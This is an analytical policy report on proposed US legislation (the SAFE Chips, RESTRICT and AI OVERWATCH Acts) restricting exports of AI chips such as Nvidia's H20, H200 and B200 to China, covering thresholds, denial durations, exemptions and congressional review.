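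The sponsors of the SAFE Chips Act appear to have chosen their bandwidth limits with the H20 in mind. The reseller Viperatech lists the chip's memory bandwidth as 4.0 terabytes (4,000 gigabytes) per second, just under the limit of 4,100 gigabytes. Its NVLink connections carry 900 gigabytes per second, against a limit of 1,100, and the two together come to 4,900, against a limit of 5,000.

That total leaves out PCIe, the ordinary connection between a chip and the rest of the computer. The H20's PCIe link carries another 128 gigabytes per second:

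4,000 + 900 + 128 = 5,028

Counted this way, the H20 is over the limit by 28, and Commerce would have to refuse it. The bill doesn't define interconnect bandwidth, but the Bureau of Industry and Security defined it in its January 2026 rule, a month after the sponsors introduced the bill. The bureau counts traffic in both directions over all of a chip's inputs and outputs, "including but not limited to connections over a system peripheral bus" such as PCIe.

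The bill doesn't refer to the bureau's existing definition, so Commerce wouldn't have to use it. Officials could still apply it if they wanted to block the H20. If they wanted to license the chip, they could count NVLink alone and point out that the limits otherwise look designed to leave the H20 out.

The result also depends on a rounded number. If the H20's memory bandwidth is 3,970 gigabytes per second, a seller could round it to 4.0 terabytes, and the total with PCIe would be 4,998. Viperatech isn't an ideal source for a margin this small, because its page also lists the H20's 16-bit speed as up to 900 trillion operations per second, about six times the usual figure. An official specification is hard to find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20?*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, a prospective buyer with the username 12150073 asked for one and was told to try the sales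 team.

Even if the SAFE Chips Act does not cover the H20, Nvidia would still need a license to ship it to China. The government has required one for the H20 since April 2025, although Tom's Hardware reported that the H20 and AMD's MI308 could continue to go to China without a license. In that case, the bill would leave the H20 requirement in place but would not oblige Commerce to deny the applications.

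### AMD's MI308 probably wouldn't stay legal

Tom's Hardware's report that the MI308 complies with all of the SAFE Chips Act's limits is doubtful. According to Asia Times, the MI308 is a version of the MI300 that AMD downgraded to meet US export limits. AMD's data sheet gives the MI300X, the standard data center model, a memory bandwidth of 5,300 gigabytes per second, above the bill's limit of 4,100.

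AMD would have had to slow the chip's memory by about 23 percent to get under the limit, and it had little reason to do so. The October 2023 export rules restricted computing power and performance density, so a company designing a chip to comply with them could leave the memory at full speed. Nvidia gave the H20 very fast memory under the same rules.

AMD's public list of GPU specifications includes the MI300X and MI325X but not the MI308, so it is only an inference that AMD kept the original memory in the MI308. If it did, Commerce would have to refuse licenses for the MI308 while Nvidia's competing H20 might still qualify. The sponsors may not have intended that result, and they could avoid it by raising both the memory limit and the limit on combined memory and interconnect bandwidth. But that would also let through a new chip with modest computing power and faster memory than the H200.

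### Why the AI OVERWATCH Act covers the H20

The wider tier of the AI OVERWATCH Act starts at a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB/s, about a third of the limit in the SAFE Chips Act. The H20 has 4,000 GB/s, nearly three times that threshold, so it falls in the tier however disputes about PCIe or rounding are resolved. The MI308 almost certainly falls in it too.

Nvidia would find it hard to redesign the H20 to stay under the combined limit of 1,700. If it kept NVLink bandwidth at 900, it would have to cut memory bandwidth by 80 percent, to below 800. The chip would then lose most of what makes it useful for inference.

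The AI OVERWATCH Act covers the widest range of chips of the three bills, but treats many of them less strictly. It would require licenses for both the H20 and H200, which Commerce could eventually grant. The SAFE Chips Act would require Commerce to deny every license application for the H200.

### Chips first marketed after January 1, 2026

The upper tier's limit on total processing performance (TPP), 21,000, matches the ceiling in the January 2026 rule. The sponsors left out the rule's other ceiling, a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB/s, and added a limit on performance density. Among chips on the market at the start of 2026, the upper tier therefore covers roughly the Blackwell generation and above.

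Newer chips face much lower limits. A chip first marketed after January 1, 2026, enters the upper tier at the ordinary 3A090 thresholds, including a TPP of 4,800. A new chip as powerful as the H200 would therefore be permanently off limits to China unless Commerce changed the definition, while the H200 itself could still get a license.

The clause addresses Nvidia's repeated practice of designing new chips to comply with each round of export controls. In March 2023, Nvidia announced the H800, a modified H100 that complied with the 2022 rules. The government stopped exports of the H800 that October, and Nvidia moved on to the H20. Without the clause, Nvidia could respond to the TPP limit of 21,000 by designing a chip with a TPP of 20,900.

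A cut-down B200 is a realistic example, since President Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow China a Blackwell chip with "30% to 50%" taken off. If Nvidia disabled half of a B200's processing cores, its TPP would fall to 18,000, below the main limit. The density limit probably wouldn't apply either, because the chip would keep both of its large dies. But if Nvidia first marketed the chip in 2026 or later, Commerce would have to deny the export license.

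The clause would still let Commerce license some new models for China because it has no bandwidth limits. A new chip with the H20's computing power and density would stay in the wider tier however fast its memory was. Nvidia could in principle release a successor in 2027 with the same TPP of 2,368 and twice the memory bandwidth. It would be a much better inference chip than the H20, and Commerce could still license it under the wider tier's conditions. The sponsors could prevent this by adding the wider tier's bandwidth limits to the clause on new chips.

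The bill also doesn't define "first marketed for sale." If Nvidia renamed the H200 or gave it faster memory, Commerce would have to decide whether the result was a new chip. It would also have to decide whether announcing a chip counts as marketing it, since companies often promote chips months before delivering any. The January 2026 rule has a firmer test, based on whether the product was commercially available in the United States when the rule came out.

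### Gaming cards, workstations and ordinary processors

The AI OVERWATCH Act and the SAFE Chips Act both exclude products that are not designed or marketed for data centers, so the Commerce Department could license even the fastest gaming card for export to China.

The SAFE Chips Act's exclusion for gaming cards does not depend on whether they are listed in 3A090 or 4A090, although Tom's Hardware described it as applying "as long as they are not listed" there.

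The RESTRICT Act is less clear about gaming cards because of the punctuation in its definition. It covers a product that is (i) in one of the listed entries, or (ii) equivalent to something that is, and (iii) designed or marketed for data centers. If (iii) applies to both (i) and (ii), the bill doesn't cover gaming cards. If it applies only to (ii), Commerce would have to deny licenses for the fastest gaming cards, because they are in 3A090. The sponsors probably meant the first reading, since the bill's stated purpose is to prohibit sales of "the most advanced artificial intelligence chips."

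Workstation cards, which are professional graphics cards for work such as engineering and film production, are harder to classify because manufacturers often sell similar versions for servers. A card loses the exclusion if its maker designed or marketed it for data centers, so a workstation brand name wouldn't protect a card that the company also advertised for servers. Even if the manufacturer dropped the advertising, the design might still show that the card was meant for data centers. For example, a card without its own fan usually relies on the airflow inside a server.

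The AI OVERWATCH Act has a second exclusion, for central processing units (CPUs) and other microprocessors that are not "graphics processing units or similar products." Without this exclusion, the bandwidth limits could unintentionally cover server CPUs, which do relatively little AI computation but can have many connections to other parts of the machine. Google might try to use the exclusion for its TPUs, which are not graphics processors, but they do the same work and would probably count as "similar products."

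The SAFE Chips Act has no exclusion for CPUs. If Commerce counted PCIe toward interconnect bandwidth, a server CPU with nine PCIe connections, each as fast as the H20's, would reach 1,152, above the limit of 1,100. Commerce would then have to refuse to license an ordinary server processor for China, even one with a fraction of the H20's computing power.

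## How long would the AI OVERWATCH and RESTRICT Acts deny licenses?

The RESTRICT Act would expire five years after becoming law, and Commerce could start loosening it after two. The AI OVERWATCH Act has no fixed dates. Under the Senate version of April 2026, Commerce would have to refuse licenses for chips like the H200 until two weeks after it sent Congress a national AI strategy, for which the bill sets no deadline. Commerce would have to refuse licenses for Blackwell-class chips indefinitely, and it couldn't change the limits that define those chips until two years after it sent the strategy.

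The version that senators put in their defense bill in July 2026 would deny licenses for 18 months instead of two years. Accounts conflict on whether the ban would simply end then.

### The RESTRICT Act

The RESTRICT Act would require the Under Secretary who runs the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to deny licenses for advanced chips going to companies in a "country of concern." The duty would begin on the day of enactment, and the bill includes no presidential waiver.

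The countries of concern are those on BIS's list of countries under a US arms embargo, plus Hong Kong and Macau. That list has more than twenty countries, including the four covered by the SAFE Chips Act (China, Russia, Iran and North Korea) as well as others such as Belarus and Venezuela. The bill uses the list as it stood on January 1, 2025, so BIS couldn't exempt China by revising the list.

The bill has a gap for Chinese companies abroad. Like the SAFE Chips Act, it requires denying licenses to any company headquartered in China. But it requires a license only for shipments to listed countries, which include more than China but not Singapore. A supplier shipping to an Alibaba data center in Singapore needs a license today only because of BIS's own rules. If BIS dropped that requirement, the supplier could ship without one.

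Under the RESTRICT Act, BIS couldn't revise the definition of an advanced chip for the first 24 months after enactment. After that, it could do so "to keep pace with technological advancements in computing," if the revision didn't harm national security and BIS had consulted the two congressional committees at least 30 days earlier. BIS would presumably judge the harm itself, and no other department would have a vote. After those 24 months, the RESTRICT Act would therefore be easier to loosen than the SAFE Chips Act, which requires a majority vote of an interagency committee.

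The other limit is a sunset clause that would terminate the whole section, including the duty to deny licenses and the license requirement, five years after enactment. BIS's own export rules would remain, and the administration then in office could keep or relax them.

If the bill became law on December 18, 2026, for example, BIS could first revise the definition on December 18, 2028, about a month before President Trump leaves office. If BIS never revised it, the denials would continue until December 18, 2031.

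### The AI OVERWATCH Act began as a pause

Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the first AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875) on December 18, 2025, the same day as the RESTRICT Act.

The text of that version has only one tier of chips, so it would have treated the H20, the H200 and the far more powerful B200 the same. Commerce would have had to deny every license until 14 days after it sent Congress a "national security strategy" on chip exports. The bill would also have ended existing licenses.

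After those 14 days, Commerce could have licensed any of the chips, even the B200, if it made certain certifications to Congress and waited 30 days. Mast's original bill would therefore have stopped sales only while the administration worked out a strategy, and then let Congress look at each license.

It would have barred Commerce from changing the definition of a covered chip for 18 months after the strategy arrived. That period wasn't the length of a ban. Once the pause was over, a license for a covered chip would only have had to go through Congress first, and keeping the definition fixed protected that review.

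### What changed by April 2026

Mast's committee approved a substitute text in January 2026, and Senator Jim Banks introduced the Senate version, S. 4456, on April 30. By then the sponsors had made several changes that affect how long Commerce would deny licenses, some of which may date from the committee's substitute:

- They added the upper tier of "restricted" chips, which covers the Blackwell generation, and ordered Commerce to deny every license for it with no end date.
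- They lengthened the freeze on the definitions from 18 months after the strategy to 24, and made it harder to change them afterwards.
- They told Commerce to deny applications for the wider tier within one business day during the pause.
- They renamed the strategy the American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy and gave it a broader subject, "a whole-of-government framework to win the artificial intelligence race."

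The list of countries changed too. Mast's first version named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela "under the regime of Nicolas Maduro Moros." S. 4456 drops Venezuela but allows the Secretary of State to add any other country that was on the arms embargo list at the start of 2026.

FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, described it as writing Trump's ban on exporting Blackwell-class chips into law. That description fits S. 4456 because of the upper tier, but it would not have fit the December version, under which Commerce could have started licensing Blackwells soon after sending its strategy.

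### How the denials work in S. 4456

#### The wider tier

Under S. 4456, Commerce would have to deny all licenses for covered chips, including the H20 and H200, from the day of enactment until 14 days after it submitted the strategy. The denial would then end without a vote or a new rule.

Sales couldn't resume right away, though, because Commerce would have to send Congress each application, with its certifications, at least 30 days before approving it. Commerce couldn't keep applications on file during the pause, since it would have to refuse each one within a business day, so sellers would have to apply or reapply after the 14 days. The first H200 license could therefore come no sooner than 44 days after the strategy.

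The requirement to deny applications within a business day would also prevent the government from leaving them pending for months. Exporters complain about such delays, but the government can approve a pending application as soon as the policy changes.

#### Licenses already issued

Any license that Commerce had already issued for a covered chip would end on the day the bill became law, regardless of the strategy. Sending the strategy wouldn't restore the old licenses, so a company that had lost one would have to apply for a new license and meet the new conditions.

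BIS licenses are generally valid for four years, so the clause could end some of them long before they would otherwise expire. The RESTRICT Act, like the SAFE Chips Act, has no such clause.

A large number of chips could be at stake. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes licensing records that Mast released in November. By May 11, 2026, Commerce had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted its H200 shipments to China. Nvidia could presumably resume them while the licenses remain valid.

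Terminating existing licenses could also affect current revenue. Nvidia still had $2.4 billion in revenue from less advanced chips in the China region in the three months to October, according to Eastland. Some of that may have come from gaming cards or other products the bill doesn't cover, but sales of covered chips under existing licenses would have to stop.

When BIS tightens a rule, it usually exempts goods already in transit. The clause in S. 4456 has no such exemption, so a shipment of H200s in transit on the day of enactment would apparently lose its license. The clause also applies to any entity "located" in China, which would include an American company's Chinese subsidiary.

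#### The upper tier

Commerce would have to deny every license for restricted chips such as the B200, even after sending the strategy. Without a new law, it could license such a chip only if the definition changed so that the chip was no longer in the upper tier.

Commerce couldn't do that until 24 months after it submitted the strategy. It would then have to meet four conditions:

1. The change poses "no adverse impact on the national security of the United States."
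2. Commerce consults the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking Committees at least 30 days before the change takes effect.
3. Commerce updates the strategy with the other departments and sends the update to the same committees, also at least 30 days ahead.
4. The Operating Committee for Export Policy, an interagency body that handles disagreements over license applications, approves the change by majority vote.

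In Mast's first version, the majority vote was the only condition.

If nobody changed the definition after 24 months, the denials would go on, as they would after the SAFE Chips Act's 30 months.

The freeze would also stop Commerce from adding chips to the upper tier, because that tier depends entirely on numbers in the bill. If a new kind of chip could do the same work as a B200 but had a lower score, Commerce could still refuse to license it under its ordinary powers, but the bill wouldn't require it to. BIS could, however, add chips to the wider tier by revising ECCN 3A090, as it could under the SAFE Chips Act.

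### What happens if the strategy is late?

Commerce would control when both periods start. The table shows how the dates would depend on the strategy if S. 4456 became law on December 18, 2026.

| Commerce sends the strategy | Automatic denial of the H200 ends | First possible H200 license | Upper-tier limits could first change |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 18, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 31, 2027 | December 18, 2028 |
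| June 18, 2027 | July 2, 2027 | August 1, 2027 | June 18, 2029 |
| December 18, 2028 | January 1, 2029 | January 31, 2029 | December 18, 2030 |
| Never | Never | Never | Never |

Each day of delay adds a day to both denial periods. Delay helps people who want to keep American chips out of China, and it probably helps Chinese chipmakers, whose customers would have fewer alternatives. It hurts Nvidia and AMD, and any administration that wants to let them sell there.

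That may be why the sponsors didn't need a deadline for the strategy. Agencies often miss the deadlines Congress sets for reports because little happens to them if they do. Here the denials would give an administration that favored H200 sales a strong reason to write the strategy quickly. An administration that opposed the sales could keep the denials in place by not writing it.

Commerce would prepare the document with the Secretaries of Defense, Energy and State and the director of the White House science office, and would coordinate with the Director of National Intelligence. Department heads who opposed the H200 sales could try to delay it, but the president could overrule them.

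A determined administration could probably finish the strategy very early. The bill lists what the strategy must discuss but sets no standard for quality, and it doesn't let the committees reject a superficial one. Commerce could write the strategy before enactment and submit it the day the bill becomes law.

The hardest part of the strategy to finish early is an assessment of China's AI chip production in fiscal years 2026 and 2027. If the drafters meant the US government's fiscal years, the second runs until September 30, 2027, so an early strategy would have to rely partly on a forecast. That seems to be allowed, because the bill requires an assessment and doesn't say that the year must be over. A committee chair who wanted to prolong the denials might still argue that such a strategy was incomplete.

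Trump leaves office on January 20, 2029. His administration could loosen the upper tier's Blackwell limits under S. 4456 only if it sent the strategy by January 20, 2027, about a month after enactment in this example. Otherwise, the decision would pass to the next president.

A president could use this to bind his successor. A strategy sent in January 2029 would freeze the limits until January 2031. But he would have had to go without H200 sales for his own last two years, because the same document that starts the 24 months on the upper tier also ends the pause on the wider tier, which covers the H200.

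### The House amendment of June 2026

In June, Mast offered the bill as an amendment to the House defense bill. *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) has the same denials, termination of existing licenses and 24-month freeze as S. 4456, so the dates in the table apply to it too.

Mast restored a provision from his first version that refers to Congress blocking an individual license by joint resolution, and he added an annual report on the Chinese military's use of AI. Neither change would affect how long the bill itself required Commerce to deny licenses.

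### What do the 18 months in the Senate defense bill mean?

The period changed in July. In Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a press release of July 14, Banks announced that his bill was in the Senate's version of the defense bill. He said it "affirms" Trump's policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips "and extends it for 18 months." (The Senate had not taken up its defense bill, because a vote to begin debate had failed that same day, as MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* recounts.)

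According to *Tech* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026), a news report that Banks reposted the next day, the new version shortens the ban on Blackwell-class chips from two years to 18 months. Neither account specifies when the 18 months would start, or whether the duty to deny licenses would then end or only the freeze on the limits.

The sponsors may have shortened the freeze from 24 months to 18 and left the duty to deny unchanged. The reference to two years suggests this, because the only two-year period in S. 4456 is the freeze, which runs from the submission of the strategy. The denials would then continue after 18 months unless Commerce changed the limits. But the reporter may have been comparing the new text with the House committee's version, in which case the comparison with S. 4456 would be a weaker guide.

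The sponsors may instead have agreed to let the ban itself lapse, perhaps to win over colleagues who wouldn't accept an indefinite one. Banks's statement that the bill extends Trump's policy "for 18 months" is more naturally read this way. Commerce could then license Blackwells after 18 months without changing the definition, and Congress would have to pass another law to stop it.

The freeze seems the more likely meaning, but only slightly. Politicians and reporters blurred the same distinction when they described the SAFE Chips Act. But the sponsors clearly did more in July than change one number, because Banks described certifications about factory capacity and remote access that aren't in S. 4456 and that resemble the conditions in the January 2026 rule.

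The other denials may have changed as well. In his release, Banks mentions the strategy but not a pause on H200 licenses or an end to existing ones. He also presents the bill as codifying the administration's current controls, which allow H200 sales case by case. Stopping those sales on the bill's first day would conflict with that description. The sponsors could have dropped the pause, or Banks could have left out a provision that would be awkward in a press release praising Trump's policy.

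The end date depends on when the denial period starts. If the 18 months ran from enactment on December 18, 2026, they would end on June 18, 2028, regardless of what Commerce did about the strategy. If they ran from the date of the strategy, they would end on June 18, 2028, at the earliest, and later if the strategy were delayed.

Cutting the period from 24 months to 18 would also give Trump more time to loosen the limits before he leaves office. If the 18 months started when his administration sent the strategy, it could send the strategy as late as July 20, 2027, and still have a chance to loosen them. If it sent the strategy promptly, he would have about seven months to do so, compared with one month under S. 4456. He might not want to, since he has repeatedly said that China shouldn't get Blackwell chips.

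### A permanent ban, or at least 18 months?

Two reports appear to conflict on how long the version in the final negotiations would block sales. On December 1, 2026, Lau and colleagues reported that the updated bill "would permanently ban" sales of the most advanced chips to China. Three days later, Eastland reported that it was meant to block sales of Blackwell-caliber chips for "at least 18 months."

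Both could be right about the same text if the duty to deny has no end date but Commerce can't change the limits for 18 months. The ban would then be permanent unless someone acted. Eastland's "at least" fits this reading better than it fits a ban that ends automatically, which would last exactly 18 months unless Congress renewed it.

They could also be describing different drafts. Lawmakers circulated revised versions during November, and one of them might have included a permanent ban that lawmakers changed back to 18 months by December. Eastland's sources said the bills had undergone "minimal changes," which makes a late reversal less likely but doesn't rule it out, because it isn't clear which version they were comparing with the final one.

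Congress had not released the final text when Eastland's report appeared on December 4. Once it does, the quickest way to tell whether the text limits how long licenses are denied will be to look for the word "until" in the sentence that orders Commerce to deny licenses for restricted chips. In S. 4456, the order on the wider tier contains that word, but the order on the upper tier does not.

### The earliest dates for a change

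The table shows the dates that would apply if each version became law on December 18, 2026, and Commerce sent any required strategy the same day. These are the earliest possible dates, and a later strategy would push back every date that depends on it.

| Version | Denial of H200 licenses could end | Denial of B200 licenses could end | How it would end |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE Chips Act, December 4, 2025 | June 18, 2029 | June 18, 2029 | Only if Commerce loosens the limits |
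| RESTRICT Act, December 18, 2025 | December 18, 2028 | December 18, 2028 | If BIS revises the definition; otherwise automatically on December 18, 2031 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, H.R. 6875, December 18, 2025 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 | Automatically, 14 days after the strategy |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, S. 4456, April 30, 2026, and House amendment, June 2026 | January 1, 2027 | December 18, 2028 | H200: automatically, 14 days after the strategy. B200: only if Commerce loosens the limits |
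| AI OVERWATCH Act, Senate defense bill, July 2026 | Unclear | June 18, 2028 | B200: probably only if Commerce loosens the limits, possibly automatically |

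## What exemptions and duties to inform Congress come with the denials?

None of the three bills exempts buyers in China, but two would make it easier for approved American companies to send chips to their own data centers in most other countries. Such a company is a "trusted United States person" under the AI OVERWATCH Act and an "approved United States person" under the RESTRICT Act. The SAFE Chips Act has no such exemption.

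Only the AI OVERWATCH Act would require the Commerce Department to tell Congress about individual sales to China, because it is the only bill that would let Commerce license some of the chips it covers. The SAFE Chips Act would require Commerce to brief Congress only before changing the definition of an advanced chip.

### American data centers abroad

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) requires licenses to ship advanced chips to many countries besides China, even when an American company is sending them to its own data center. S. 4456, the April 2026 Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, would exempt a trusted company from those requirements on two conditions. The chips couldn't go to Hong Kong, Macau or any country under a US arms embargo, a group that includes mainland China. The company or its subsidiary would also have to keep ownership and control of the chips once they were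 running.

If BIS approved Microsoft, for example, the company could ship chips to its own data center in the United Arab Emirates without applying for a license, but it couldn't use the exemption to sell them to an Emirati company.

The exemption doesn't require the destination to be an ally, although FDD Action describes it as fast-tracking exports to allies. It also covers the most powerful chips, because the bill defines a restricted chip as a type of covered chip. A trusted company could therefore install B200s without a license in countries where it now needs one.

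BIS would set the detailed standards, but each bill lists conditions that the standards must include:

| Condition | AI OVERWATCH Act (S. 4456) | RESTRICT Act |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership from countries of concern | At most 10 percent in total | At most 10 percent, possibly for each owner |
| Computing power outside the United States | At most half of the company's total | No limit |
| Security | Physical, cyber and remote access security, plus safe repair and disposal | Physical, cyber and remote access security |
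| Customers | "Robust" checks on who they are | Same |
| Suppliers | A preference for factories that support American chipmaking | None |
| Yearly check | Audit or attestation | Audit or attestation |
| Deadline for BIS's standards | 90 days after enactment, with public input first | 90 days after enactment |

S. 4456 limits computing power abroad by total processing performance (TPP), not by the number of chips. A company with 100,000 H200s in the United States would have a domestic TPP of about 1.58 billion and could install up to the same TPP abroad, or about 44,000 B200s. The limit suits large cloud companies with most of their data centers at home. An American company that built mainly in the Gulf or Southeast Asia couldn't qualify.

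The two ownership caps differ in how they add up shares and in which owners they count. S. 4456 caps ownership at "an aggregate 10 percent", so a company with two Chinese shareholders holding 8 percent each would exceed the cap. The RESTRICT Act leaves out "aggregate" and bars "any entity" in a country of concern from holding more than 10 percent, so the same company could argue that it met the cap because neither shareholder exceeds 10 percent alone. S. 4456 also counts an owner based elsewhere that does most of its business in a country of concern, while the RESTRICT Act counts only owners that reside or are domiciled in one.

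Neither bill necessarily requires an annual audit, because BIS could instead accept an attestation, which might be only a signed statement from the company that it had followed the rules. BIS could also demand outside audits. Its choice would matter a great deal because BIS would no longer review each shipment in advance.

The RESTRICT Act's exemption may not be enough to let an approved company ship chips without a license. According to the bill's text, the exemption would lift only the license requirement that the bill itself creates. BIS's existing requirements would remain unless BIS changed its own rules. The sponsors probably expected BIS to change them, because one of the bill's stated purposes is the "safe and efficient transfer of chips" to approved companies abroad.

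#### Renting chips to Chinese customers

A company can keep ownership and control of its chips while renting computing time to a customer in China. Both bills would have BIS set remote access standards for approved companies, but their stated aim is to prevent "illicit" access, which might not include rentals that other rules allow.

Negotiators have since addressed this in the AI OVERWATCH Act. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that the White House had added provisions on Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centers. Eastland reported in December that the version leaders had agreed on included such language, which Senator Dave McCormick backed. The provisions' wording will determine whether a trusted company could still rent chips to Chinese AI firms.

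### What would Commerce have to tell Congress?

S. 4456 would bar BIS from issuing a general license, which approves a whole class of sales. At least 30 days before approving any license for a wider-tier chip such as the H200, BIS would have to send the application and the proposed license to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. This requirement has no minimum value, so it would apply even to the sale of one chip.

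The documents would have to include:

- the number of chips, their classification and their technical specifications
- the final buyer or user
- every condition on the license
- four certifications, on military use, domestic supply, America's lead in computing power, and national security, with the analysis behind each
- an assessment of how the sale would affect American leadership in AI, including the country's global market share in AI models, cloud services and chips

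If the Director of National Intelligence had a different view on the last item, Commerce would have to include that too.

#### Military use

The certification on military use is the hardest to make honestly. Commerce would have to certify that the license included enforceable ways to ensure that the buyer "has not, does not, and will not" support China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. It would also have to certify that the US government had no information to the contrary.

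A large Chinese cloud company probably has police forces or other government agencies as customers. Chinese law also requires companies to help the security services, and the bill would require Commerce to explain how the license conditions dealt with that. A strict reading of the certification could rule out most large Chinese technology companies. Under the January 2026 rule, the exporter instead certifies that the chips themselves are not for military use, so a buyer's other government work matters less.

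#### Supply and computing power

For the certification on supply, Commerce would have to find that the sale wouldn't hurt the US defense industrial base, including American buyers' access to chips and high-bandwidth memory. A seller with finished H200s in a warehouse could make a good case. The case would be harder to make if the manufacturer still had to build the chips, because they would use memory that could go into chips for American customers.

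Commerce would also have to certify that the sale wouldn't adversely affect America's lead over China in installed computing power. No sale could meet a literal reading of that requirement, because every chip sent to China narrows the lead slightly. Commerce would presumably answer that a small sale makes no meaningful difference.

But Commerce would certify each license separately. FDD Action's *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) cites an estimate by Chris McGuire, a former US official, that exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029. Commerce could approve the same number in 300 licenses of 10,000 chips and call each one insignificant. The bill doesn't require Commerce to report a running total, though the committees could add up the notices themselves.

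#### The July version looks weaker

The certifications changed when senators added the bill to their defense bill in July 2026. According to the Office of Senator Jim Banks, the Commerce Department would have to certify that a sale wouldn't undermine American supply, divert factory capacity, violate existing controls on buyers and uses, or help unauthorized people gain remote access.

A sale can comply with existing controls even if the buyer has worked for the Chinese military, so Commerce could make this certification much more easily than the one in S. 4456. Banks doesn't mention the certifications on computing power and national security either. The new text may have dropped them, or he may have left them out of a short summary.

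### Could Congress block a license?

The Senate bill, S. 4456, requires only that Commerce wait out the 30 days. The June 2026 House amendment would bar Commerce from issuing the license if Congress enacted a joint resolution against it within that period. The resolution could name the buyer and give the number and type of chips, but it couldn't disclose anything else from the application.

A joint resolution, like a bill, has to pass both chambers and then go to the president, whose own administration would have just proposed the license. If he vetoes the resolution, overriding him takes two thirds of the members voting in each chamber, or 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes.

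Congress can't give itself an easier way to block licenses than passing a law. It used to write "legislative vetoes" into laws, which let one or both chambers, or sometimes a single committee, cancel an executive decision without the president. *INS v. Chadha* (1983) concerned a law that let either chamber overturn certain immigration decisions. As the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* explains, the Supreme Court found legislative vetoes unconstitutional because they changed the law without being passed by both chambers and sent to the president.

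#### The record on arms sales

Representative Brian Mast compared his bill to the controls on sales of military equipment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*. The president must notify Congress of large arms sales, usually 30 days in advance, and Congress can block them by joint resolution. From 1974 the law let Congress block them by concurrent resolution, which doesn't go to the president, but Congress replaced that procedure in 1986, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha*.

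Members of Congress had introduced 298 resolutions against arms sales by December 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). One became law in 1985 and led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan, but none has permanently blocked a sale. Even under the old procedure, opponents of Reagan's 1981 sale of radar aircraft to Saudi Arabia won in the House by 301 to 111 but lost in the Senate by 52 to 48.

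In 2019 the Senate passed 22 resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The House passed three, President Trump vetoed them, and the Senate failed to override the vetoes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026).

Blocking a chip license would probably be even harder than blocking an arms sale. The arms sales law lets a senator force a vote if the Foreign Relations Committee hasn't acted within 10 days, and it limits debate to 10 hours. The House chip text has no such procedure, so Senate leaders could decline to schedule a vote, or opponents could prolong debate past the deadline. The chip bills are stricter in one respect, though, because neither text lets the president skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency. The arms sales law does, and the administration used that power for several sales in March 2026.

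Given this record, S. 4456 is only slightly weaker without the joint resolution. Congress could still pass an ordinary law against a license, which would need the same votes and face the same risk of a veto.

The notice itself may matter more. The State Department tells the foreign affairs committees about major arms sales before it sends formal notice, and it generally doesn't go ahead while a member has a serious objection. The Congressional Research Service found that opposition in Congress has changed the timing and contents of some sales. The chip bills don't create this kind of early review, but Commerce could adopt one to avoid a public fight. Representative Darrell Issa suggested something similar, moving the review of chip licenses to the start of the process so that it wouldn't hold up production.

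### An application for 10,000 H200s

Suppose S. 4456 becomes law on December 18, 2026, and Commerce sends Congress the required AI strategy the same day. The automatic denials end on January 1, 2027. An American exporter then wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a cloud company in Hangzhou.

1. **The exporter applies on January 4.** If it had applied in December, BIS would have had to refuse within one business day. The H200 is in the wider tier, so BIS can now consider a license.

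2. **BIS reviews the sale with other departments.** The January 2026 rule still applies, because the bill doesn't repeal it. The exporter must therefore meet that rule's conditions as well. If BIS decides to refuse, it doesn't have to tell Congress.

3. **BIS decides to approve and notifies Congress on March 1.** It sends both committees the documents, including the four certifications. The chips have a combined TPP of about 158 million, equal to about 4,400 B200s, and Commerce must explain why adding that much computing power in China wouldn't reduce the American lead.

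4. **The committees have until March 31.** Members can question officials, hold a hearing or press Commerce to change the conditions. They can't reject the certifications. Under the House text, a joint resolution would have to become law before March 31, including any vote to override a veto.

5. **BIS can issue the license on March 31.** That is 86 days after the application, though the review in the second step could take much longer than the eight weeks assumed here.

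Both texts extend the wait to 60 days for notices sent from July 10 through September 7, when Congress usually takes a long recess. If BIS notified Congress on July 12, 2027, it couldn't approve the sale until September 10. But under the House text, a joint resolution would still have to become law within 30 days, so that deadline could pass during the recess while the license was still pending.

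S. 4456 wouldn't require BIS to tell Congress, after issuing a license, whether the chips had arrived or how the buyer was using them. The House text would require a yearly report on the Chinese military's use of AI, including how the military exploits American chip technology, but the report wouldn't have to trace the chips sold under any particular license.

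## What has happened to the bills in Congress?

None of the bills had become law by December 5, 2026. The SAFE Chips Act and the RESTRICT Act appear to have stalled in committee right after introduction. A House committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January, and by early December congressional leaders had agreed to put a revised version in the final defense bill. They hadn't published the defense bill's text, and neither chamber had voted on it.

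| Measure | Furthest step | Date |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | The Senate passed it in the fiscal 2026 defense bill, and negotiators then dropped it | October to December 2025 |
| SAFE Chips Act (S. 3374) | Introduced and sent to the Senate Banking Committee | December 4, 2025 |
| RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879) | Introduced and sent to the House Foreign Affairs Committee | December 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act, House bill (H.R. 6875) | The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it, 42–2 | January 2026 |
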